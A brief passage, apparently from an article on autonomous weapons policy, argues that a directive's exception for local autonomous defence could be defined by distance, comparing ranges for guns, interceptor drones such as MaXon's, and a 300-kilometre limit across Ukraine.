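Interceptor drones fly much farther than bullets, so range is likely to test the exception sooner than any argument about principle. A revised directive could define "local" as a distance. A limit of 3 kilometres would cover guns, and 30 would cover interceptors like MaXon's. With a limit of 300 kilometres, a single launcher in the middle of Ukraine could fire on its own across nearly half the country.
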